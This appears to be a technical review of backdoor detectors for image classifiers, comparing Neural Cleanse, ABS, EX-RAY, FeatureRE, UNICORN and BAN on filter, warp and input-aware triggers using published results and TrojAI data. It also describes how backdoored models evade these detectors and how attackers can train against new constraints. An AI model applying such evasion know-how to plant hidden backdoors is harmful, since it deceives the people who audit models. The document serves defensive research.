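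Attack papers still tend to treat a single index below 2 as proof of evasion. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports maximum indices of 0.81 and 1.65 for two versions of its attack on CIFAR-10 and 1.32 for a clean model, and concludes that the attack is robust to Neural Cleanse. One backdoored model scores below the clean model and the other above it, but we can't tell whether these differences mean anything without the spread over several runs and several clean models.

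Repeating the search from several random starting points would help to distinguish a search that missed a small patch from a model that has none. If the target label's norm varies widely between runs, the search is unreliable, and the smallest norm is the most credible result. If every run ends at about the same large norm, a small patch is less likely to exist, though all the runs may have failed in the same way. For each image, Xiang and colleagues restart the search until four attempts in a row add nothing new.

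It also helps to run the search on a model of the same design with a plain white square as its trigger. If the search misses the square, as it did in several of Qiu and colleagues' networks, then a miss on a warp can't be attributed to warping. The ISSBA paper includes this comparison, which makes its low indices more informative than they would be alone.

The recovered patch's success rate is also useful if the experimenter measures it on images that the search did not use. In Tao and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the goal was 90% success on the 50 images used for the search, but Neural Cleanse's patches averaged only 42% on new images. A patch that often fails on new images is a poor estimate of what the network responds to. High success alone is weak evidence of a backdoor, because the search also reaches it for clean labels, as *Pick your Poison* (2023) confirms.

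The most direct test of the search is to score a small patch found by another method with Neural Cleanse's own loss. If the patch works on 99% of images and has a smaller mask norm than Neural Cleanse's result, the search failed. If its norm is no smaller, the optimiser was not the problem, and the other method must have succeeded because it uses a different form of trigger or a different measure of size. Tao and colleagues found small triggers in the WaNet models that would suit this test, but they report only the triggers' anomaly indices.

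## Filter triggers: does detection return when the search covers colour changes?

If Neural Cleanse misses filter backdoors because a mask and a pattern cannot describe a filter, then a detector that searches over colour changes should find them in the same models. If it misses them because the mask norm is large, a detector could keep the mask and pattern and just stop judging labels by their norms. Most published detectors for filters change both the search and the way they judge labels, which makes it harder to tell from their results which explanation is right.

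### How ABS searches for a filter

*ABS* (2019) reports the earliest test. Liu, Lee and colleagues, who knew of no previous work on filter backdoors, scanned 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. The triggers included two Instagram filters, Nashville and Gotham. For each filter, they trained three models on each of seven combinations of dataset and network, one each with 1%, 9% and 50% of the training images poisoned. They also trained one ImageNet model per filter, which brought the total to 44 filter models. None had an extra training step like WaNet's noise mode, so the third explanation has little bearing on these results.

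ABS (artificial brain stimulation) assumes that a backdoor leaves at least one neuron that can raise the target label's output by itself. ABS runs the model on one clean image per label. For each neuron, it holds the rest of the layer fixed, varies that neuron's activation and records how each label's output changes. In the paper's example, increasing a neuron's activation from its normal value of 20 to 70 raises the output for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, which is enough to change the classification.

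Many neurons in a clean model also raise some label, so ABS ranks them. For each neuron and label, it takes the smallest rise across all images of other classes, because a trigger has to work on all of them. It then scores each neuron by subtracting its second-largest rise from its largest. A neuron that raises "deer" by at least 5 and "horse" by at least 4.5 scores only 0.5, and it probably represents something the two animals have in common. A neuron that raises "deer" by at least 5 and every other label by at most 1 scores at least 4. The ten highest-scoring neurons go on to the next step.

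For each of these neurons, ABS looks for a change to the image that activates it strongly while disturbing the other neurons in its layer as little as possible. When it searches for a patch, the change is a mask and a pattern, as in Neural Cleanse, with a heavy penalty once the mask exceeds a fixed size. When it searches for a filter, the new image is

$$x' = [\,x,\ \max(x),\ \min(x),\ \text{avg}(x)\,]\cdot A$$

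Here max, min and avg are the largest, smallest and average values in a small window around each pixel, and A is a set of weights that the search adjusts. This formula has no mask. A term in the loss keeps the change small by rewarding structural similarity (SSIM), a score from −1 to 1 for how alike two images look.

If its weights can mix the colour channels, the ABS filter search can average red, green and blue, which no blend can do. It can also raise local contrast. For example, 1.5x − 0.5·avg(x) raises a pixel's brightness from 0.6 to 0.65 when its surroundings average 0.5. But the formula as printed has no constant term, so it cannot add the same amount of pink everywhere, and a completely black area stays black. This puts a plain tint, which Neural Cleanse can describe exactly, slightly outside the ABS filter search, so the two searches overlap but neither contains the other.

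Nashville is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues described it as pastel and slightly pink, which a blend can roughly reproduce. Liu, Lee and colleagues write that it makes the image yellowish and increases the contrast, and a blend cannot increase contrast. If they are right, both of their filters are outside Neural Cleanse's search space. Both are inside the search space of ABS, which its designers limited to filters that a single layer of weights can describe.

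### ABS and Neural Cleanse on the same models

The comparison gave these results, in percent. "Pixel triggers" are patches and noise. Neural Cleanse had access to the full training set.

| Dataset and network | ABS, pixel triggers | ABS, filters | Neural Cleanse, pixel triggers | Neural Cleanse, filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 98 | 98 | 67 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 98 | 97 | 60 | 33 |
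| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 100 | 98 | 73 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 100 | 98 | 73 | 17 |
| Traffic signs, NiN | 100 | 99 | 78 | 22 |
| Traffic signs, VGG | 99 | 100 | 60 | 33 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet110 | 98 | 100 | 67 | 33 |

The paper's detection rates measure different things for Neural Cleanse and ABS. The Neural Cleanse rate is the share of models in which it flagged the target label, averaged over five runs. The ABS rate is the average share of images that its recovered trigger sends to the target label, so 98% doesn't mean that ABS caught 98% of the models.

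The success rates of the triggers ABS recovered from filter models don't overlap with those from clean models, although the gap on CIFAR-10 is narrow. In the filter models, the recovered triggers worked on 90% to 100% of images. In the clean models, the best one worked on 80% of images for two of the CIFAR-10 networks, 60% for the other two and between 33% and 65% for the traffic signs. The paper gives one figure for each network's clean models, without separating patches from filters, so we can't tell how many false alarms the filter search would cause by itself.

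Neural Cleanse did much worse on filters than on pixel triggers, catching about 25% of the filter models and 68% of the pixel-trigger models, averaged over the seven rows. There were only six filter models per network, so each one changes that network's detection rate by about 17 percentage points. Some of the detections may be luck, since a detection counted whenever the target was among the labels Neural Cleanse flagged.

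The result fits the first explanation, but ABS differs from Neural Cleanse in other ways that matter, including how it handles trigger size. Most of the patches covered about 6% of the image. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse caught every patch that covered up to 4% of the image and none that covered more than 6%. Liu, Lee and colleagues report that ABS isn't sensitive to trigger size, so it can do better than Neural Cleanse even when the trigger's form isn't the problem.

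ABS also uses a chosen neuron to guide its search, which may be part of why it does better on filters. Neural Cleanse has no such guide, and its results depended on the random starting point. On one CIFAR-10 model with a yellow rectangle as its trigger and "airplane" as its target label, it found something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs and something that looked like a wing in the other 40%. This is an example of the fourth explanation.

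The comparison doesn't include a useful control, which would be to run ABS's patch search on the filter models. If that search found nothing, the filter search would explain the detections. If it found small patches that worked, the neuron guidance or the different test would be enough to explain them.

### Filters in the TrojAI competition

TrojAI tested filter backdoors on a much larger scale. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started the programme in 2020, and the standards institute NIST ran each team's detector on models the team had never seen. About half of the models had a backdoor. In the early image rounds, the models classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and the trigger was either a coloured polygon or an Instagram filter. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026),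 notes that the filters challenged detectors designed to find a compact patch.

They report that trigger inversion achieved acceptable scores in more than half of the rounds. They list 17 rounds: five on image classification, five on text, two each on object detection, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity, and one on large language models. The image classification results follow, with cross-entropy in brackets.

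| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 (0.30) | | |
| August 2020 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.88 (0.47) | 0.71 (6.19) |
| December 2020 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.91 (0.37) | 0.65 (1.54) |
| February 2021 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.93 (0.34) | 0.61 (1.35) |
| September 2022 | | 0.86 (0.48) | |

The first number is the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes, and a detector that always assigns a probability of 50% gets 0.69. "Acceptable" overstates some of these entries, since Indiana's cross-entropy was above 0.69 in all three of its rounds.

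These scores combine polygons and filters, but we can still estimate how well the teams did on filters. The AUC is an average over the backdoored models. Half of those in the training data for August and December 2020 had filters, so a detector that was perfect on polygons and guessed on filters would score 0.75 on that mix. In February 2021, 361 of 504 had filters, and the same detector would score 0.64. Purdue and SRI scored far above these values each time. If the hidden test models had the same mix as the training data, Purdue's AUC of 0.90 in February 2021 means that its AUC on filters alone was at least 0.86.

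So at least two teams could detect filter backdoors, but the table doesn't show whether they did it by searching over filters, because it names the teams and not the methods behind each score. One of SRI's methods, TopoTrigger, searches for compact patches and passes their shape, colour and effect to a classifier trained on example models. Such a classifier could learn that models with filter backdoors produce unusual patches, even though no patch resembles the filter.

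Reese and colleagues also list the limits of trigger inversion. It assumes that the trigger is consistent and "small (in the feature space)", and it can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same label or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. A filter changes nearly every pixel but may make only a small, regular change in the network's feature space, in which case inversion could work as long as it doesn't measure size in pixels.

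Inversion is also slow and needs careful tuning. In one object-detection round, teams had ten minutes per model, while existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average. A second search for filters adds to that time.

### False alarms from the filter search

A broader search finds more triggers in clean models too. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) measured this on the TrojAI training data in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*. They ran the patch search from *ABS*, which has the same first author, on the polygon models and its filter search on the filter models, and compared each set with the same clean models. They then added their own method, EX-RAY, to remove false alarms.

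| Round and trigger | Backdoored models caught by ABS | Clean models flagged by ABS | Caught with EX-RAY | Clean models flagged with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020, polygons | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 | 198 | 19 |
| August 2020, filters | 260 of 276 | 293 of 552 | 204 | 32 |
| December 2020, polygons | 235 of 252 | 208 of 504 | 200 | 46 |
| December 2020, filters | 213 of 252 | 334 of 504 | 149 | 39 |
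| February 2021, polygons | 137 of 143 | 355 of 504 | 105 | 53 |
| February 2021, filters | 331 of 361 | 376 of 504 | 242 | 46 |

Without EX-RAY, the filter search caught 85% to 94% of the filter models, but it also flagged 53% to 75% of the clean ones. It flagged more clean models than the patch search did in every round. A defender who doesn't know the type of trigger has to run both searches and would have at least as many false alarms as the worse one produces.

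The filter search's verdicts were less accurate than calling every model clean. The search was right for 63%, 53% and 53% of the models in the three filter comparisons. Calling every model clean would have been right for 67% in the first two and 58% in the third.

The numbers are high partly because Liu, Shen and colleagues set loose limits on trigger size, so that ABS would miss few backdoors and EX-RAY would have plenty of false alarms to remove. But many clean models do contain natural triggers, the paper's name for changes like those behind Neural Cleanse's false alarms. For example, if two traffic signs differ only in the symbol at their centre, a patch that imitates the symbol will change the label. The organisers trained later models to resist such changes. In February 2021 they also supplied only two to five clean images per class, down from ten to twenty, so a change could easily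 work on all of them by chance.

EX-RAY checks whether a recovered trigger imitates the natural difference between two classes. Suppose the trigger turns images of class V into class T. At a layer inside the network, EX-RAY looks for the smallest set of features that distinguishes V from T, meaning that swapping their activations between an image of V and an image of T also swaps the model's two answers. It then does the same for images of V with and without the trigger. If the two sets are similar, the trigger works by adding or removing ordinary features of the classes, and EX-RAY treats it as natural. If they differ, it flags the model.

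In practice, each feature gets a weight between 0 and 1 that says how much of it EX-RAY has to swap. The similarity test adds up the smaller of the two weights for every feature and compares the sum with the smaller of the two totals:

$$\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i) > 0.8\cdot\min\Big(\sum_i a_i,\ \sum_i b_i\Big)$$

Here a holds the weights for the two classes and b those for the trigger. Take three features with a = (1, 0.5, 0) and b = (0.9, 0, 0.1). The overlap is 0.9 and the smaller total is 1, so the trigger counts as natural. With b = (0.1, 0, 0.9), the overlap is only 0.1 and EX-RAY flags the model. (A second check can still clear a trigger that fails this one, if each set of features can do the other's job.)

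EX-RAY reduced the false alarms from the filter search to between 6% and 9% of clean models. But it also lost many real backdoors, so the share of filter models caught fell to 74%, 59% and 67%. On the hidden test models, with polygons and filters combined, the AUC rose from 0.74, 0.82 and 0.55 with ABS alone to about 0.90 in all three rounds. EX-RAY added an average of 95 seconds per model to the 337 seconds ABS needed.

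Limiting the search by visual similarity instead of the mask norm gives filter triggers a fairer chance of being found, but the defender still has to choose how large a change to allow. In the December 2020 round, ABS with EX-RAY caught 115 of the 252 filter models and flagged 9 clean ones when the recovered filter had to leave the image very similar to the original (an SSIM of 0.9). Lowering the requirement to 0.7 raised detections to 178 and false alarms to 90.

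### The new search or the new measure of size

ABS replaced the mask and pattern with a colour transformation, and the mask norm with SSIM, so we can't tell from its success with filters which change mattered more. The best evidence on this comes from work on another kind of trigger, where Liu, Shen and colleagues kept the Neural Cleanse search and changed only the test that follows it.

The trigger was a reflection, like the faint second picture in a photograph taken through a window, and it can cover the whole image, as a filter does. On 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, Neural Cleanse caught five of the backdoored models and flagged five of the clean ones, which is no better than chance. EX-RAY, applied to the triggers from the same search, caught ten backdoored models and flagged three clean ones. The search still looked for a mask and a pattern, so the improvement must come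 from no longer relying on the mask norm. The sample is small, and EX-RAY still missed half of the backdoored models.

The norm is therefore part of the problem for triggers that cover the whole image, consistent with the second explanation. The first explanation may account for the remaining misses, though the search may also have failed for other reasons.

Liu, Shen and colleagues also combined Neural Cleanse with EX-RAY on TrojAI models, but only on those with polygon triggers, because they regard Neural Cleanse as unable to handle filters. That is reasonable for a black-and-white filter but not for a plain tint. Testing the combination separately on tints and black-and-white filters would show how much the norm and the search space each contribute to missed detections. If the norm is the main obstacle, the combination should recover both kinds of backdoor, and if the search space is,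 it should recover mostly the tints.

Until somebody runs that test, the filter results only partly support the first explanation. Detectors that search over colour changes find most filter backdoors that a search for patches would probably miss, but they either flag more than half of all clean models or miss a quarter to two fifths of the backdoors. They also no longer measure trigger size by the mask norm, and the reflection experiment suggests that this change alone would have restored some of the detections.

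## Warps and sample-specific triggers: does detection return with a wider search?

A detector can search for a filter as a single colour rule, but to cover warps and input-aware triggers, it has to let the change depend on the whole image. A search this broad will also find many ways to fool a clean model, and the detectors below differ mainly in how they handle that problem.

### How FeatureRE searches

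Wang, Mei and colleagues replaced the mask and pattern with a U-Net, a neural network that takes an image and returns an altered one. A U-Net can in principle imitate a filter, a warp or a patch that differs from image to image. Their method, FeatureRE, then uses the classifier's internal workings to identify which of the many possible changes resemble a backdoor.

The idea comes from a look at six backdoored CIFAR-10 models, each with a different kind of trigger. Wang, Mei and colleagues examined the activations, the numbers that a network's units output, in the last convolutional layer. In the units that mattered most to the backdoor, most triggered images had similar values whatever the picture showed, even when the trigger was a warp or a new patch each time. (They had picked these units for their importance to the backdoor, so some agreement was to be expected.)

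A trigger whose pixels vary can therefore still be a fixed pattern inside the network, and FeatureRE looks for a mask and a pattern there. Let A be the part of the model up to the last convolutional layer and B the rest, and let a = A(x) be the activations for a clean image x. The search looks for a mask m and pattern t for which

$$B\big((1-m)\cdot a + m\cdot t\big)$$

gives the target label. This is the blend from Neural Cleanse, applied to activations instead of pixels. The pattern is not free, however. It has to be the average of the activations that the U-Net's altered images produce, which ties it to something an attacker could do to a real image.

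Suppose the layer has only four activations, and a clean picture of a cat gives (2, 0, 1, 3). If the mask selects the third activation and the pattern's value there is 5, B receives (2, 0, 5, 3). In a backdoored model, B might then output "airplane" for this cat and for any other picture whose third activation is set to 5.

The search has three limits. The altered image must stay close to the original, with a mean squared difference of at most 0.15. The selected activations must be nearly the same for all altered images, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25, so values of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 would pass but 1, 5 and 9 would not. The mask may cover at most 5% of the activations. FeatureRE flags a model if replacing the selected activations with the pattern's values produces the target label for more than 80% of images.

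### What FeatureRE caught

Wang, Mei and colleagues trained 20 backdoored ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10 for each of four triggers and compared them with 20 clean ones. Every detector received ten clean images per class. Two of the four competing detectors, K-Arm and TABOR, build on Neural Cleanse's search. K-Arm spends more time on promising labels, and TABOR also penalizes oversized or cluttered masks. The other two were ABS and DeepInspect, which trains a neural network to generate triggers.

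| Models flagged, out of 20 | K-Arm | TABOR | ABS | DeepInspect | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 20 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Filter | 0 | 5 | 13 | 6 | 18 |
| WaNet | 9 | 3 | 11 | 11 | 18 |
| Input-aware | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| Clean models (false alarms) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Each detector had the same number of false alarms in all four comparisons, so the comparisons probably share one set of 20 clean models. FeatureRE's false-alarm rate would then be based on one error in 20 models, so the true rate could be as high as about 25%.

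TABOR flagged as many clean models as WaNet or input-aware ones, so it could not tell clean models from backdoored ones. K-Arm did much better on WaNet, catching nine of the 20 models without a false alarm, even though it searches for a fixed mask and pattern, which cannot describe a warp. ABS caught 11. In smaller tests with ten WaNet models per dataset, K-Arm caught five on MNIST and four on traffic signs, while FeatureRE caught nine and eight.

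These results, like Nguyen and Tran's own comparison, count against the simplest version of the first explanation. Roughly half of the WaNet models apparently contained a shortcut that a fixed patch could use. Tao and colleagues had found such shortcuts in the four models they downloaded.

FeatureRE's advantage was largest on the input-aware attack, where it caught 19 models and the others caught two to four. The attack trains the network not to respond to patches made for other images, but this doesn't stop a U-Net, which can draw a different patch on each image.

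The shared signal is clearest late in the network. FeatureRE classified 85% of the input-aware and clean models correctly when Wang, Mei and colleagues split the model after the ninth convolutional layer, and 95% when they split it after the last one. The early layers still process patches of different colours in different places, and the later ones seem to reduce them to one signal.

FeatureRE probably found the attacker's backdoor rather than some other weakness in the same model. Detection alone doesn't prove this, but a repair experiment supports it. Wang, Mei and colleagues reversed the sign of the activations the search had selected, then applied the attacker's real trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 98.2% to 0.04% for WaNet and from 92.4% to 0.4% for the input-aware attack, while accuracy on clean images dropped by at most 0.2 percentage points. The real triggers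 therefore work through activations the search had identified.

It is harder to say which part of FeatureRE made the difference. It allows more kinds of image change, but it also searches one pair of source and target classes at a time, so a change has to work on only one class of images. It also ignores the mask norm in pixels and doesn't compare labels with each other. The pairwise search probably explains why it caught nine of ten models whose trigger moved every class to the next one in the list, a kind of backdoor that Neural Cleanse's ordinary search can't be expected to find.

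The evidence on ISSBA is thin. FeatureRE caught four of five backdoored ImageNet models and flagged none of five clean ones. Four out of five is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%. Wang, Mei and colleagues ran no other detector on these models, so we can't tell whether K-Arm or Neural Cleanse would have caught the same four.

### Neural Cleanse on warps and filters

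The FeatureRE comparison did not include Neural Cleanse. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) later tested it on 20 backdoored models for each of three triggers. Neural Cleanse detected 19 models with a fixed patch, two with a filter and eight with WaNet, and it wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. K-Arm and TABOR had the same counts as in the FeatureRE comparison, including false alarms, so both papers probably tested the same models.

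Neural Cleanse's eight WaNet models would be more informative if we knew whether the researchers had trained them with the noise mode. The main text of the FeatureRE paper doesn't specify this. The *UNICORN* paper gives the original attack's warp strength and grid size and notes that WaNet's attacker can change the training to resist defences, but it doesn't mention the noise mode either.

Neural Cleanse caught 40% of Nguyen and Tran's 20 models, which doesn't fit either possibility well. It should have caught most of them if they were trained without the noise mode, and hardly any if they were trained with it. One plausible explanation is that the models were trained with the noise mode, but it removed the small shortcuts in only some training runs. A single anomaly index per dataset would not reveal this variation. Having only a hundred clean images may also have hurt Neural Cleanse, since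 so few images leave room for patches that work on them and few others.

Another measurement in the *UNICORN* paper bears on the cause. It is how often each method's recovered triggers worked on images not used in the search. All the models were ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| Picture blended into the image | 90.8% | 99.7% |
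| Sine-wave stripes | 89.7% | 99.2% |
| Three Instagram filters | 63.6% to 73.9% | 94.6% to 97.5% |
| WaNet | 61.9% | 99.95% |

The blended picture and the stripes cover the whole image, as filters and warps do, but they are the same in every image. Neural Cleanse recovered triggers for them that worked on about 90% of new images, almost as many as for the patch. Its triggers for the filters and the warp often failed.

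This separates the first two explanations better than the detection counts do. A large mask norm can stop the outlier test from flagging a label without stopping the recovered trigger from working. If size were the only obstacle, Neural Cleanse should have done as badly on the stripes as on the warp. On this measure, its success depends on whether the trigger is a fixed picture, as the first explanation predicts.

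*Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result for stripes. It tests none of the four triggers discussed here, but it runs Neural Cleanse on models whose trigger is a set of stripes across the whole image. Neural Cleanse identified only 11% of the infected labels on MNIST and 10% on traffic signs. The search itself seems to have failed, because the recovered triggers changed the label of only 30% of the MNIST images and 8% of the traffic signs, while Neural Cleanse is supposed to adjust its search until more than 99% succeed. The low detection rates are therefore weak evidence for the second explanation, although such stripes can have a large mask norm.

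### Is the wider search enough by itself?

UNICORN widens the search differently from FeatureRE. One U-Net, P, converts the image into another representation. The method applies a mask and a pattern there, and a second U-Net, Q, converts the result back into an image:

$$x' = Q\big((1-m)\cdot P(x) + m\cdot t\big)$$

This formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's when P and Q leave the image unchanged. Otherwise, a small mask in the new representation can change every pixel of the image. The mask may cover up to 10% of the new representation, Q must undo P almost exactly, and the altered image must look similar to the original.

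UNICORN adds a further constraint, which the paper calls disentanglement. It combines a small set of late activations from an altered image with the remaining activations from a different, clean image, and the classifier must still choose the target label. In the example with four activations, the third value would come from an altered cat image and the other three from a clean truck image, and the classifier would have to answer "airplane".

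UNICORN detected 19 of the 20 patch models, all 20 filter models and 18 of the 20 WaNet models, with one false alarm. It took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. The paper includes no test on the input-aware attack or ISSBA.

Wang, Mei and colleagues also tested the two additions separately, which few papers in this area do. For the 1977 filter, another Instagram effect, the recovered triggers worked on the following shares of new images:

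| Search | Without the activation constraint | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Mask and pattern (ResNet18) | 63.6% | 70.4% |
| UNICORN (EfficientNetB0) | 63.2% | 92.4% |

Adding the constraint to Neural Cleanse raised its detection accuracy only from 52.5% to 55%, which is one more correct verdict out of 40. Widening the search without the constraint gave triggers no better than Neural Cleanse's, so only the combination of the wider search and the constraint worked. The two rows come from different networks, but UNICORN with the constraint also reached 96.5% on ResNet18, so the network probably doesn't explain the difference.

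Removing a constraint can make the result worse on new images, because a free search may settle on a change that happens to suit the hundred images used for the search. On those hundred images, a perfect optimiser could never do worse with fewer restrictions. The constraint seems to steer the search towards changes that work on any image, as the attacker's trigger does.

For this filter, the limits of a mask and a pattern are a cause of the misses, but removing those limits is not enough. The evidence for WaNet is less complete. Without the activation constraint, UNICORN's success rate fell from 85.9% to 58.8% on EfficientNetB0, but the paper doesn't report Neural Cleanse with the constraint on a WaNet model. A better-guided mask-and-pattern search might have detected some of the WaNet models that Neural Cleanse missed.

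### A fixed picture can also work

*DISTIL* (2025) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. It generates candidate triggers with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, DISTIL uses the tested classifier's gradients to steer the picture towards a suspected target label and away from a source label. It then adds the finished picture to images of the source class, and flags the classifier if the target label's average probability is far enough above the source label's.

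DISTIL adds the same picture to every image of a class, so its search cannot describe a warp or an input-aware trigger any better than the additive search of Xiang and colleagues can. What it changes is the kind of picture that the search produces, since the diffusion model favours coherent images over scattered pixels. In tests where the attacks assigned a different target to each class, it had the following accuracies:

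| Attack | Accuracy of DISTIL |
|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 90.8% |
| Input-aware | 89.6% |
| ISSBA (listed there as SSBA) | 84.6% |
| WaNet | 82% |

The gap between the patch and the warp is less than nine percentage points. In the FeatureRE comparison, K-Arm's accuracy dropped from 100% on patches to 55% on the input-aware attack. If DISTIL's figures are correct, many of these models respond to one fixed picture per pair of classes, even though the attacker's trigger isn't a fixed picture.

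That wouldn't mean a small mask exists. DISTIL's algorithm doesn't limit how much of the image its picture changes, so the pictures that work may be large, and Neural Cleanse's failure to find a small mask would then be correct. The table also includes no other detector, so these models may have been easy to scan. The result weakens the claim that only a transformation can activate such a backdoor, but it doesn't refute the third explanation, that training removes the small patches.

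### Detectors without a trigger in the pixels

BTI-DBF, from 2024, relies even more on the activations. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, describe how it works and where it fails. It first looks for a mask that divides the late activations into a part that leads to correct answers and a part that leads to wrong ones:

$$\min_m\; L\big(B(m\cdot a),\, y\big) - L\big(B((1-m)\cdot a),\, y\big)$$

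Here y is the correct label and L is the classification loss. BTI-DBF then trains a generator to alter images so that the first part stays the same and the second part changes as much as possible. This avoids a separate search for every label.

This formula doesn't limit the size of the mask. Xu and colleagues argue that the optimiser therefore tends to fill the mask with ones, leaving no activations in the second part. They report that BTI-DBF can then miss ordinary BadNets patches, because a patch changes the late activations less distinctly than more elaborate triggers do. A method designed for warps can thus miss the white square that Neural Cleanse detected in 2019. They fixed this by adding a penalty on the mask's size, as Neural Cleanse does for pixels.

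They make the same criticism of FeatureRE and UNICORN, which they say depend too much on backdoor features that stand out clearly from the rest. Tests of the two methods don't support this for patches, since FeatureRE detected all 20 patch models and UNICORN detected 19. However, the methods' designers ran those tests and chose the settings.

Xu and colleagues' own detector, BAN, changes the classifier's weights rather than computing a change to the image. Each weight may move by a limited fraction of its value. With a limit of 0.3, a weight of 0.5 could move to anything between 0.35 and 0.65. Within this limit, BAN chooses the changes that cause the most mistakes on clean images. In a clean model, these mistakes spread over many labels. In a backdoored model, many of them go to the target label, because the backdoor already provides a route there. BAN then uses a mask on the late activations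 to strengthen this effect, and flags the model if the mistakes concentrate on one label.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, disturbing the weights and applying the mask greatly reduced accuracy on clean images in models with WaNet, input-aware and BadNets backdoors, but not in clean models. BAN's average detection rate was about 10% higher than BTI-DBF's.

BAN's results show that a warp-triggered backdoor leaves a trace in the weights that a detector can find without a formula for the trigger. In the FeatureRE paper, a classifier that other researchers had designed to recognise backdoored models from examples also caught 16 of 20 WaNet models, with four false alarms among 20 clean ones. Neural Cleanse therefore misses these backdoors because it looks only for a small fixed patch, not because they are hard to detect in general.

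### Clean models and new constraints

The main objection to a wider search is that it can also succeed on clean models, as ABS's filter search can. Limiting how much the U-Net can change an image prevents it from replacing every image with a picture of an airplane. However, it can still make small changes fitted to each image, and these can fool clean models too.

FeatureRE's limit on pixel changes is fairly loose. If its preprocessing scales pixel values to a standard deviation of 1, as is common, the limit of 0.15 on mean squared difference allows a typical change of about 0.39 standard deviations. On CIFAR-10, that is about 25 steps out of 255, more than twice the typical change that ISSBA makes on ImageNet. The pixel limit alone would probably prevent few false alarms on clean models.

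The *UNICORN* paper acknowledges that inversion without a further constraint would yield "general transformations which are not specific to the injected backdoor". A detector with a wide search must therefore assume something about how a backdoor differs from any other change that produces the target label. Neural Cleanse assumes that the attacker's patch is unusually small. FeatureRE and UNICORN assume that a few late activations determine the model's output regardless of the rest of the image. This second assumption covers more kinds of trigger, but whether it holds still depends on how attackers train their models.

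FeatureRE's false alarms depend on how strictly it enforces its limits. Wang, Mei and colleagues varied each limit on the input-aware models:

| Limit | Setting | Backdoored models caught, out of 20 | Clean models flagged, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the image | 0.05 | 18 | 0 |
| | 0.15 (default) | 19 | 1 |
| | 0.35 | 20 | 3 |
| Share of activations | 3% | 17 | 0 |
| | 5% (default) | 19 | 1 |
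| | 10% | 19 | 2 |

They describe the method as insensitive to these settings, and accuracy stayed above 90%. But looser limits produced more false alarms, which is consistent with the objection. The test also used only one type of network and one dataset, so it doesn't show whether the same limits suit other models.

A later evaluation suggests that they may not. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* tests Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN on a new attack that edits a trained model's weights directly. None of the four triggers appears in the test, and on average the three detectors performed close to chance. Whether FeatureRE flagged a model depended almost entirely on the type of network. For a small convolutional network, it flagged all ten clean models trained on CIFAR-10, all ten on traffic signs and eight of ten on house numbers. It flagged none of the ResNet-18 or vision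 transformer models, clean or backdoored.

(The clean models in this test had slight random noise in some of their weights. They gave the same answers as the original models on at least 97% of images, so the noise is unlikely to have created anything like a backdoor.)

One possible reason is the limit on the activations' standard deviation. Wang, Mei and colleagues note that the scale of activations is arbitrary. Multiplying a layer's outputs by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the network's answers unchanged, but makes the standard deviation of those outputs ten times as large. A fixed limit of 0.25 could therefore be strict for one network and have almost no effect on another. Expressing the limit relative to each activation's normal spread would avoid this, but nobody seems to have tested whether it would also remove the false alarms.

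Attackers can also train against a new constraint. When Wang, Mei and colleagues added a training term that made the backdoor's activations depend on the rest of the image, FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, though the model's accuracy on clean images also fell from 94.3% to 87.4%.
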